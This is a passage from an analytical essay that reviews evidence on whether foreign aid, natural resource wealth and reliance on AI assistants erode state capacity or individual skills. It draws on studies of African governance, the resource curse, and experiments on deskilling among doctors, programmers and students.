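Knack found that countries with more aid had worse scores for bureaucracy, corruption and the rule of law, according to a commercial service that rates countries for foreign investors. He and Bräutigam then combined the three scores into an 18-point scale for 32 African countries between 1982 and 1997. They controlled for each country's starting score, population growth, income growth and political violence. Aid was about 22% of national income in Zambia and 5% in Botswana, and a gap of that size went with a loss of about one point, though this could easily have been chance. When they used instruments for aid, such as a country's population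 and its former colonial ruler, the estimate grew and became more reliable, and 12 percentage points of extra aid went with a one-point loss.

Those instruments are used because small countries and former colonies get more aid however well they are governed. But colonial rulers also left behind courts and civil services, good or bad, so a colonial past may affect governance directly. Bräutigam and Knack ran the usual checks and found no problem, though with 32 countries such checks don't rule out much.

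They also found that each extra percentage point of national income received in aid went with a fall of about a third of a point in tax revenue. On that estimate, a government that receives $3 of aid collects $1 less in tax, so it has $2 more to spend but its tax office does less. The estimate uses only 24 countries, and one of them is Sudan, where taxes supposedly fell from 81% of GDP to 6.8%. The first figure is almost certainly an error, because no ordinary government collects that much, and an error that large could affect the whole estimate.

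The most alarming result concerns democracy. Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2005), in *The curse of aid*, followed 108 countries from 1960 to 1999 in five-year periods. When a country's aid reached the level that only a quarter of cases exceeded, its score on a ten-point index of democracy fell by 0.6 to 1 point. The 2008 version puts the fall at between 0.5 and almost 1. The equivalent fall for oil was only 0.02, so they concluded that aid was the bigger curse. (Collier had found the reverse, but he was comparing how successful the two kinds of income had been in Africa, not their effect on democracy.)

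Their results become hard to believe when extended over decades. They calculate that aid averaging just 1.9% of GDP over the 40 years would have eliminated whatever democracy a typical recipient started with. Yet Goldsmith's tables show that Benin, Cape Verde, Malawi, Mali, and São Tomé and Príncipe all received aid worth more than 10% of national income in the 1990s, and the monitoring group Freedom House rated all five as free at the end of the decade. Across Africa, opposition candidates won power 17 times in the 1990s and only once before then. Aid may still have slowed this change, but its effect can't have been as large as they calculate.

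Goldsmith concluded that aid had been a small net benefit to African states' ability to govern democratically and support a market economy. He objected to the idea that aid simply rescues governments from the results of their mistakes. Some leaders want reform for their own reasons, as in Ghana and Uganda, where conditions had become desperate. Aid also brings training and new ideas about how to govern.

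Jones and Tarp (2015), in *Does foreign aid harm political institutions?*, reached a similar conclusion with more data, from 104 countries between 1983 and 2010. They averaged five measures: democracy, the number of people who can block a decision, limits on the executive, freedom from political terror, and the independence of judges. Extra aid worth 1% of GDP was associated with very small gains in this average, about 2% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely countries differ) over the following four years and perhaps 5–8% in the long run.

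The improvement came mainly from what Jones and Tarp call governance aid, which pays for things such as public administration, civic groups and human rights work. A steady extra 1% of GDP in this aid was associated with a long-run improvement of 20–50% of a standard deviation. Aid for industry, farming and roads showed no clear benefit and was associated with harm in some estimates. Other aid, including social spending and emergency relief, was associated with a small improvement in some estimates. But governance aid was only about a tenth of the total, so an extra 1% of GDP would be an enormous increase for most countries. Donors may also send governance aid to governments that have already decided to reform. Jones and Tarp tried to account for this in several ways, but they didn't claim to have proved that the aid caused the improvement.

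The two sides partly measure different things. Bräutigam and Knack's scores rate how well officials do their jobs, while Jones and Tarp chose measures of the political rules because data on bureaucratic performance were patchy. A country that held its first free election in the same year that its tax office lost its best staff could count as a success by Jones and Tarp's measures and a failure by Bräutigam and Knack's. Only the loss of staff bears directly on state capacity. Jones and Tarp cautiously suggest that aid may have improved the formal structure of institutions more than their behavior, as one would expect if some of the improvement were mimicry.

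A country's history may also explain part of the disagreement. Suppose that aid has no effect, but that countries with a long tradition of central government gain one point over thirty years while the others gain nothing. If donors give the first group aid worth 5% of its income and the second group 15%, ten extra percentage points of aid will seem to reduce a country's gain by one point.

Broich, Szirmai and Thomsson, in *Precolonial Centralization, Foreign Aid and Modern State Capacity in Africa*, think something like this misled earlier researchers. They measured the share of each country's people whose ethnic groups had governments above the level of the village or petty chiefdom before colonial rule. Countries with a low share have tended to receive more aid. When the analysis left out this share, extra aid worth 10% of GDP was associated with a drop in bureaucratic quality of about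 0.55 points on a four-point scale between 1984 and 2014. When the analysis included it, the drop was 0.30 points, and the margin of error included zero.

That weakens the case against aid, but 0.30 is still more than half of the original estimate, and 36 countries are too few to show that the true effect is zero. The historical explanation is also a little strange, because precolonial government had hardly any connection to the quality of the bureaucracy in 1986 but a strong one by 2014. Broich and his co-authors think that older institutions became important again as colonial influence faded. This is possible, but one can fit this kind of explanation to a pattern after seeing it.

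The studies agree more about timing. In Bräutigam and Knack's data, the harm is clear before 1990 but too uncertain to distinguish from zero afterwards. Broich and colleagues find that history accounts for most of the apparent harm after 1996 but almost none of it between 1984 and 1995. Jones and Tarp find clearer benefits from the mid-1990s on. During the Cold War, donors often paid governments for their loyalty, and later they became more interested in how those governments ruled. So heavy aid probably weakened some African bureaucracies in the 1980s, but there is no good evidence that aid in general has done so since.

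An average near zero could also hide large effects in opposite directions. Dutta, Leeson and Williamson, in *Amplification Effect*, argue that aid makes democracies more democratic and dictatorships more dictatorial. If they are right, the average effect depends mostly on which countries are in the sample.

### Countries that outgrew aid

South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana all used large amounts of aid to build stronger states, and spent some of it on improving their civil services. Taiwan and Botswana also relied on private firms for growth instead of nationalising them, which later gave them a tax base.

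Taiwan and South Korea also lost their American aid, which had been generous in the 1950s. Knack notes that economists often credit the end of this aid with the reforms that both governments made in the 1960s. This resembles the case of the yarn factory whose owner cuts costs only because she believes the tariff will expire. But both governments had other reasons to reform, including hostile neighbours, and losing aid could just as well bankrupt a state that had not prepared.

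Few countries have followed them. In the late 1970s, 17 African countries received aid worth more than 10% of national income. By the 1990s only Botswana and Seychelles had clearly dropped below that level, while many other countries had risen above it. Botswana still received $83 per person a year, compared with about $30 for Africa as a whole, but its economy had grown so much, with the help of diamonds, that the aid was small relative to national income.

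Goldsmith points out that Mauritius, which people often add to this list, never received much aid relative to its income. It is more useful as an example of how to use foreign experts. Bräutigam and Knack say that Mauritius and Botswana both used them well, and Mauritius was unusual in Africa for having an established civil service at independence. An adviser there had colleagues who could learn from her and carry on when she left, whereas in a ministry with one accountant she would probably have ended up doing the accounts herself.

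These countries show that a state can take a lot of aid and still build capacity. But because we picked them for having succeeded, we can't tell from them alone what made the difference. Some countries that still depend on aid may also have had capable planning offices and able leaders, but were set back by a war or a collapse in the price of copper.

### When the aid stops

The clearest test of capacity is whether institutions keep working after aid ends. Knack describes a series of projects in which donors set up rural institutions in the Dominican Republic to their own specifications. The institutions broke down when the foreign money ended.

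In 2025 the United States ran a much larger version of this test, though not as an experiment, when it closed its main aid agency, USAID, and cancelled most of its programmes within a few months. Some governments found money quickly. In February, for example, Nigeria's parliament added about $200 million to the health budget to cover part of the loss.

When aid is cut, the money is the easiest part to replace if the government has funds of its own. In 1996–97, 70% of donor funding in Tanzania didn't appear in the government's budget. A finance minister can't take over a programme funded that way until somebody finds out what it was paying for, who worked on it and where they have gone. If donors had instead paid for the ministry's own clinics and staff, she would only need to find money for the salaries. The older research therefore implies that a country whose aid ran through its ministries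 should have recovered faster from the cuts than an equally poor one whose aid went around them. Comparing the same service in countries with the two arrangements would be a good way to test this prediction.

A service can collapse when aid stops even if the aid did no damage. Suppose the charity in Uganda had left after three years. In a village that never had a government health worker, families would have lost their care and been back where they started. In a village where the charity had hired the government's volunteer, they would have been worse off than before the charity came, unless she went back to working unpaid. An observer arriving a week later would find no care in either village, and could tell the two cases apart only by knowing what the government had been able to do before the aid began.

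## Does resource wealth weaken states and skills?

When a government loses aid, it soon becomes clear what it can do without the money. Oil can fund a government for fifty years, so researchers may have to wait decades to see how it manages without oil revenue. They have instead compared places that earn more from natural resources with places that earn less. They first studied economic growth, which is at best an indirect sign of capacity, and argued for years about whether resources slow it.

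### Slower growth among resource exporters

*Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (Sachs and Warner, 1997), an extended version of a 1995 paper, popularized the argument that resource-rich countries grow more slowly, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Sachs and Warner compared each country's exports of farm products, minerals and fuels in 1970, as a share of GDP, with its growth over the next twenty years. Countries with a share of 32% grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than countries with the average share of 16%, after adjusting for how rich each was at the start. At that rate, a country that would otherwise have grown by 2% a year would be 10% richer after twenty years instead of 49% richer. Their lowest estimate of the slowdown was about 0.6 points a year.

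The effect remained when they controlled for investment, export prices, the rule of law and openness to trade, which they measured with the index that Rodríguez and Rodrik later criticised. They leaned towards Dutch disease as the explanation and found some signs of it, since manufacturing exports grew more slowly in resource-rich countries.

They also suggested how a resource curse could hold back skills. Suppose that education makes people better at factory work but not at cutting hair, and that oil money makes haircuts pay better than factory work. Young people then have no reason to study. In a country without oil they do study, and some become better teachers than the ones they had, so the skills gap between the two countries widens with each generation.

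When Sachs and Warner left the 11 oil exporters out of one of their main comparisons, the effect hardly changed, so oil can't have been the main reason for their result. Oil may well have done harm too, since seven other oil economies, for which they lacked full data, all grew slowly. The check still counts somewhat against the view that unearned income does the damage, because on that view crops should be mostly harmless.

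### When it pays to chase the oil money

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik argued in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006) that the average concealed two very different groups of countries. In their model, an entrepreneur can produce something or can "grab", which means spending her time getting hold of oil money, for example by courting the minister who hands out contracts. Institutions determine how much more of the money grabbers get than producers. Let $R$ be the oil money, $N$ the number of entrepreneurs and $\pi$ what each earns from production when all of them produce. If a producer gets a fraction $\lambda$ of the oil money that a grabber gets, everyone will produce as long as

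$$\lambda \geq \frac{R}{R + N\pi}$$

Suppose ten entrepreneurs can each earn $10,000 from production and oil brings in $100,000. The threshold is then 0.5, so nobody gains by switching to grabbing if producers get at least half as much of the oil money as grabbers do. If the price of oil triples, the threshold rises to 0.75. Institutions that were good enough before the boom may therefore fail during it. Once grabbing has started, more oil makes the country poorer, because each business that closes takes customers from the others.

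They tested this on Sachs and Warner's data for 87 countries, scoring institutions from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Where the score was 0.3, extra resource exports worth 10% of national income went with about 1 point less growth a year. At 0.6 the loss was half a point, and at 0.93 it disappeared. Only 15 countries scored that high, including Norway, Canada and Australia, so in most countries resource exports still went with slower growth, though the loss was smaller where institutions were better.

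The result is plausible, but the timing of the data weakens it. Ratings of this kind go back only to the early 1980s, while the growth they are meant to explain began in 1965, so a country that had prospered could have earned a better rating by then. Mehlum and colleagues cite a study that used instrumental variables for institutions and found a similar pattern, though some of its estimates lost statistical significance when the sample shrank. Their paper *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* also discusses a "double resource curse", in which resources damage the institutions a country needs to cope with them.

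### Rich in minerals or poor in everything else

Like commodity dependence, the share of resource exports in GDP can be high simply because a country produces little else. Suppose two countries each export $1,000 worth of copper per person, but one has a GDP of $4,000 per person and the other $40,000. Copper exports are 25% of GDP in the first and 2.5% in the second. By this measure the first looks ten times as rich in copper, though it exports no more per person. Whatever stopped it from building factories before 1970 may also have slowed its growth afterwards. The Broker's *The resource curse hype* argues that countries with bad institutions attract little investment, so they grow slowly and continue to depend on commodities.

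In *The resource curse revisited and revised*, Brunnschweiler and Bulte (2008) distinguished a country's dependence on resources from its abundance of them, which they measured using World Bank estimates of the value of its underground fuels and minerals. When they treated dependence as partly a result of a country's other problems, they found that it had no effect on growth, and that countries with more underground wealth grew faster. They suggested that the evidence for a resource curse was misleading.

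Their measure of abundance was also flawed. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke pointed out in *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"* (2010) that the World Bank's figures for 2000 assumed every deposit would last another 20 years, although typical reserves of hard coal would last more than a century. The Bank's estimate of a country's underground wealth was therefore 18.3 times its resource earnings at the time, after costs. A well-run country that was good at finding and digging up its minerals would look as if nature had given it more of them.

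Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke also found that Brunnschweiler and Bulte had accidentally used the wrong GDP figures. When they reran the analysis with data on the reserves themselves, they found neither a curse nor a blessing on average. But resource exports went with faster growth in stable countries, while in countries where growth was already erratic, they made it more erratic and therefore slower. Such volatility could also affect capacity, because a ministry that hires engineers when oil is at $100 a barrel and dismisses them when it falls to $50 may never keep anyone long enough to get good at the job.

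By this time there were dozens of studies, and two groups of researchers pooled them. One group, Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2016), collected 605 estimates from 43 studies in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*. About 40% of the papers found that resources slowed growth, 40% found no effect and 20% found that resources sped it up. After adjusting for differences in method and for journals' preference for certain results, they judged that overall support for a resource curse was weak.

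Dauvin and Guerreiro (2016), in *The Paradox of Plenty*, used a larger set of 1,419 estimates and found a mild resource curse in developing countries but none in rich ones. Whether a statistically significant result was positive or negative depended largely on the measure used. Of the significant results based on resource dependence, 80% were negative, while 72% of those based on resource abundance were positive.

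The newest evidence supports the same conclusion. Viguié (2026), in *The Natural Resources Curse and Critical Raw Materials*, studied 30 of the minerals the European Union considers critical to its economy, using production data from 1970 to 2019. He found no reliable effect on growth and concluded that the apparent harm from depending on these minerals came largely from reverse causation and similar problems.

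### Who got the oil money

Growth figures can't show whether oil makes governments less accountable. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tested that claim by comparing countries with their own pasts, using some records that go back to 1800. They examined 53 countries that relied on resources. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in eight of them and advance in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

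Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data to reply. Countries with oil democratized after the 1970s, but countries without it democratized further and faster. Looking only at the oil countries had hidden this difference. Countries also produced hardly any oil for most of the two centuries studied. No country produced $100 worth per person in a year (at 2007 prices) until 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

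Between 1940 and 1980, countries above that $100 line became democracies at almost the same rate as countries below it. After 1980, countries below the line became democracies at more than twice the rate of those above it. With the line set at $500, the rate was five times as high.

Andersen and Ross think the change happened because governments took over the industry. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Then one government after another nationalised its oil or forced better terms on the companies. By one estimate they cite, this raised governments' share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If they are right, oil that had done little to keep dictators in power began to do so once the money went to the state. The third view predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if extracting oil is harmful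 in itself.

Andersen and Ross admit that they can't prove it, because the records of nationalisation aren't good enough. The size of the effect is also uncertain. They estimate that $2,618 more oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change began in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Eight of the 11 countries above the $500 line in 1970 were Arab states, which may have stayed undemocratic for other reasons, although Andersen and Ross did account for regional trends. All of this evidence is more about accountability than capacity.

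### Towns with oil money

Comparing towns within a country gets closer to measuring capacity, because researchers can check what local officials did with the resource revenue. The towns also share a currency and a legal system, so most institutions are roughly the same across them.

In 2013 the economists Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels published a study of oil in Brazil, much of which lies offshore. Brazilian law gives a share of the royalties to municipalities on the coast facing an oil field, so they receive money even if hardly anyone there works on the rigs. Municipalities with more oil revenue reported spending much more on areas such as housing, schools, health and roads. But surveys and official records showed that services and household incomes had improved much less than the spending implied, if at all. Some of the missing money probably went into corruption. The study doesn't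 show that officials became worse at running schools, only that they hardly improved despite receiving much more money.

The economist Luis Martínez found that extra property-tax revenue improved education, health and water supply in Colombian municipalities more than the same amount of extra oil royalties did. He compared increases in tax revenue that followed updates to the register of land values with increases in royalties that followed rises in the world oil price. Extra royalties also led to more misconduct cases against local officials. A general inability to spend sudden windfalls well would not explain the difference between the two kinds of revenue. People who have just received a bigger tax bill may take more interest in how the mayor spends the money, while few know what the town earns from oil. Towns with oil may differ from the others in ways that affect the comparison, but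 this is still the most direct test of whether the source of a government's income affects how well it performs.

Local institutions seem to matter in Africa too. According to *Margin Play* (2026), a study of planned oil drilling off northern Brazil, Roland Hodler, Michael Lechner and Paul Raschky compared 3,800 African districts and found that resource income did more good where institutions were stronger. *Commodity Booms, Local State Capacity, and Development* (2024) describes similar research, which found that after a mine opened, people saw the most improvement in their local economy where they thought institutions worked well. This second finding is weaker because people may rate their institutions more favorably when the local economy is doing well.

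Hunt Allcott and Daniel Keniston tested for Dutch disease in American counties through several oil and gas booms, from the 1960s on. Wages rose during the booms, as the theory predicts, but manufacturing grew as well. Many factories supplied the oil industry, and others sold to local people, who now had more to spend. Factories that did neither, like the shirt factories in the earlier example, shrank. Allcott and Keniston found no sign that the booms left manufacturers less productive.

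An oil boom could squeeze factories harder across a whole nation than in these counties, which can attract workers from the rest of the country. Much of the royalty money also goes to private landowners, so the counties are a poor test of how oil affects a government. Still, the American factories had to make drilling equipment while the Brazilian municipalities only received royalties, and this contrast fits the Norwegian finding that productivity rises when oil brings more work but not when it brings only a higher price.

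### Oil, mines and schooling

In 2001 the Icelandic economist Thorvaldur Gylfason reported that countries with a larger share of their wealth in natural capital tended to spend less of their income on education, to have fewer expected years of schooling for girls and to enrol fewer of their teenagers in secondary school. He thought that people and governments with plentiful resources might become overconfident and see less need to build skills.

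His measure has the same flaw as dependence, as Viguié notes, because total wealth includes the value of people's skills and of machines and buildings. Suppose two countries each have $20,000 worth of minerals and land per person, but one has $80,000 per person in skills and machines and the other has $20,000. Natural capital is 20% of wealth in the first and 50% in the second, so a country can appear richer in minerals because it has less education. When the economist Jean-Philippe Stijns used the value of minerals per person instead, he found that countries with more of them tended to have more schooling. That may be partly because countries with good schools are better at finding and extracting minerals.

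Local evidence is more convincing, and it concerns jobs rather than government revenue. Dan Black, Terra McKinnish and Seth Sanders studied the 1970s coal boom in Appalachia, a mining region of the eastern United States, where mining jobs paid well and did not require a diploma. They found that high-school enrolment fell during the boom and recovered in the bust, and estimated that a lasting 10% rise in the pay of low-skilled workers could reduce enrolment by as much as 5–7%. Mexican teenagers faced the same choice between school and work when an export factory opened nearby, so the effect has little to do with minerals as such. An offshore field that hires a few engineers wouldn't draw students out of school, and might even lead a few people to study engineering.

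Years of schooling are also an imperfect measure of skill. Citizens of the Gulf states that Beblawi described may have lacked practice more than education.

### Rules for saving and spending the money

Norway and Botswana are the usual examples of countries that handled resource wealth well, and Nigeria and Venezuela of countries that didn't.

| | When the money came | Rule for saving or spending it | What happened |
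|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1970s, in an old democracy with a working civil service | From 2001, spend only the expected return on an oil fund, at first 4% a year and now 3% | Governments have broadly kept to it |
| Botswana | 1970s, soon after independence, with very few trained officials | From the 1990s, spend mineral revenue only on investment, including health and education | Mostly kept, but savings ran low when diamond sales slumped |
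| Nigeria | 1970s, after two coups and a civil war | From 2004, save what oil earns above the price assumed in the budget | Savings fell from about $20 billion to under $4 billion in 2009–10 |
| Venezuela | 1920s, under a dictator | From 1998, save what oil earns above a set price | The government kept changing the rule and nearly emptied the fund within five years |

Norway's rule works against Dutch disease as well as waste, because the fund invests only abroad. If the government in the shirt example had put each day's $230 of oil money in foreign shares and spent 3% of it a year, each day's deposit would have added only $6.90 a year to spending, but would have kept adding it after the oil ran out.

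But the rule can't explain why Norway coped with its first decades of oil, because it came more than thirty years after the discovery. The fund received its first deposit only in 1996. Nigeria and Venezuela had sensible rules on paper. In Nigeria, state governors wanted the money shared out, and no firm law stopped the federal government from agreeing. The rules therefore seem to be mostly a product of good institutions. A country without good institutions can copy the Norwegian fund in a year, much as it can copy a procurement law, but it can still spend the money that the fund is meant to save.

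Botswana suggests which institutions matter most. Mehlum and colleagues cite research that credits its good institutions for its success, whereas Bräutigam counts them as weak when aid began. They may be describing different things. Botswana had 22 university graduates at independence in 1966, so by most definitions its state had very little capacity. But its chiefs had long had to listen to criticism at public meetings, and its first president let the central government take the rights to minerals, including those under his own people's land. If Botswana is typical, limits on rulers matter more than skilled officials before the money arrives, because a country can train officials later. Venezuela is harder to fit in because Mehlum and colleagues' score put it in the better half of resource-rich countries.

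Botswana's recent experience partly tests what a state can still do when its resource revenue falls, a test that oil states can postpone. Diamonds still made up most of its exports when the market slumped, and its economy shrank in 2024. In August 2025 the government declared a public health emergency because hospitals were short of medicines. The clinics and trained nurses that diamonds had paid for remained, but the country had never developed enough other industries to pay for the medicines.

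### Which versions of the curse survive

The broad claim that natural resources slow growth has not held up. The evidence for harmful political effects is stronger. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviewed the research and concluded that oil makes dictatorships last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. He also linked it to the outbreak of civil war in poorer countries under certain conditions. The evidence for other minerals is weaker.

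The best-supported claim about capacity is that governments do less with money they didn't have to raise. The Brazilian and Colombian studies show this most clearly, though they mainly show governments failing to build capacity rather than losing it. There is much less evidence that oil destroys skills a country already had. Dutch disease can close factories, but in Norway and the American counties, extracting oil gave other firms difficult work.

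## Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

The Egyptian weavers who won export orders got better at weaving because they had to correct the faults in their rugs themselves. If the buyers had sent a machine to correct the faults, the weavers would have sold the same rugs but learned much less. Delegating a person's or institution's work to an AI system can resemble either arrangement.

Some of what economists found about countries and firms should apply to people too. People get better at a task by doing it, so they miss that practice when they delegate the task to AI. Their work can still improve, so a manager who sees only finished reports can't tell whether her staff could still write one without AI.

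The comparison with trade also fails because a country that imports cloth has to sell something to pay for it, so its people keep practising some kind of work. A person can delegate a budget, a letter and a computer program to AI in one afternoon, for a small fee, without having to become good at anything else.

AI is also cheap to copy. In the cloth and grain example, the stronger country left grain to the weaker one because every worker it sent to a farm was one fewer at the looms. But a company that runs another copy of an AI system gives up only some computing time. While computing is scarce, some tasks will still be cheaper to leave to people, but people may earn or learn little from doing them.

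Countries and individuals also lose skills differently. A country loses weaving over decades, and may have to rebuild workshops and find new customers to get it back. A person can get rusty in months but can start practising again right away. The history of lost industries is therefore weak evidence of how fast people lose skills or whether they can recover them. Experiments on people are more useful. Some concern deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of use, and others concern never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start.

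### Doctors without the software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now draw a box on the screen around anything that resembles one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use such software. The centres still did some examinations without it, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after, 1,443 patients in all. In these examinations, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and 22.4% after.

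If the software caused the fall, it led doctors to miss adenomas in about six more patients per 100 than they had a few months earlier. The margin of error is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 patients per 100, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so another change that winter, such as in the doctors' workload, could explain part of the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that evidence of this kind doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

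*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

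| | Before AI | With AI | After giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were about as likely to find a polyp in the last phase as they had been at the start. Without the adjustment, they seemed to have kept some of their improvement, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which made polyps more likely. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed in any phase.

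Timing is the most likely reason for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A doctor used to the software may search less carefully on days without it, then return to her old habits once she knows it is gone for good. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the Polish researchers, also suspected that over-reliance was part of the explanation. If so, the Polish doctors could still recognize an adenoma but were searching less carefully. That would be a lapse in performance more than a loss of capacity, though the effect on patients would be the same.

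Other explanations are possible. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may have taken little notice of it, in which case they were unlikely to become dependent on it. The Norwegian study also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which the software is especially good at finding, so it could have missed growing carelessness about the smallest ones. And three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. To settle the matter, researchers could take the software away from doctors like the Polish ones and see whether their detection rates recover.

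Neither study provides much evidence on the effects of decades of reliance. Research on airline pilots, cited in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), covers longer periods. Pilots who had relied on automation for years could still handle the controls well, but many did badly at the mental work the automation had taken over, such as keeping track of the aircraft's situation. This fits the idea that people lose only the skills they stop using.

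### Learning something new with AI

Beginners have no old habits to go back to. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

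The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group was only slightly faster, and the difference in time could easily have been due to chance. Everyone in the AI group finished, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably how they learned.

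Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of them by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
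| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The programmers who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and they scored almost as well as the group without AI. But these groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or capable.

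In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the programmers told not to use AI used it anyway. To use the assistant in the main study, people had to type questions, which made them think a little about the problem. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents that need less prompting to reduce learning more.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect among high-school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4. The pupils solved more problems while they had it, but after four 90-minute sessions they scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than classmates who had never used it. A version that gave other pupils hints instead of answers did much less harm. Park and colleagues write that this version eliminated the decline, while Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, write that the hints only reduced it.

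Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

That comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying answers. In the second experiment, they tested everyone on easy fractions before handing out the assistant. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly,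 compared with 89% for the others.

People don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The people without AI had just practised on a dozen problems, which may have improved their results, and the people with AI may have found it tedious to go back to working by hand. Participants also earned the same amount regardless of how well they did. So these experiments show how quickly people can lose the will to make an effort, rather than the ability to do the work, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. Losing the will to try could still harm ability over time, because people who give up sooner get less practice.

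In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the people who never had AI. As with the programmers, people chose how to use the assistant, although all the groups had done about equally well on the first test.

People can also overestimate what they have learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people consistently did better with AI than they could alone, so their performance with it was a poor guide to how they did afterwards.

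### People who learned from AI

Other people have become more capable after using AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents whose software suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the software resolved about 15% more problems on average. During outages, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before it was introduced. Outages are a good test of capacity because agents lose the software's help at times nobody chose.

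Trainee doctors may have learned from AI too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with polyp-detection software and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unassisted examinations each, the doctors who had trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The software-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because they had learned from the software's frequent alerts to search thoroughly. But with only three doctors in each group, one especially careful trainee could account for much of the difference.

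*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments on learning with AI. In one, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised people's scores on later tests they took without it. The gain was enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile, and most of it remained a week later. People who asked the assistant to explain things gained most, while those who asked it to write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access.

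In most of these cases, people still did the difficult part themselves, as the successful suppliers of multinationals did. The software suggested a reply or marked a spot on the screen, and a person decided what to do. People get much less practice when an assistant writes the whole program for them.

People may also use AI differently if they expect to have to work without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice records showed signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this was not the case among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. The contests may have given people a reason to learn, or may just have selected those who were learning anyway, and the study can't fully separate these explanations.

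### How skill and reliance feed each other

These experiments last minutes or months, so researchers have turned to mathematical models to ask what might happen over years. In Huang and Vishnoi (2026), *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, a person faces a stream of similar tasks and delegates a share $p$ of them. Her skill is $\theta$ and the AI's is $\theta_a$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The two quantities change over time as follows:

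$$\dot{\theta} = \theta(1-\theta)\,[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\theta]$$

$$\dot{p} = \kappa p(1-p)\,[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2]$$

In the first equation, she learns from the tasks she does herself, and learns more when her skill is further from its maximum. She forgets in proportion to how much she delegates, at a rate set by $\Delta$. In the second, she compares her errors with the AI's and delegates more if the AI does better, and $\kappa$ sets how fast she adjusts. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

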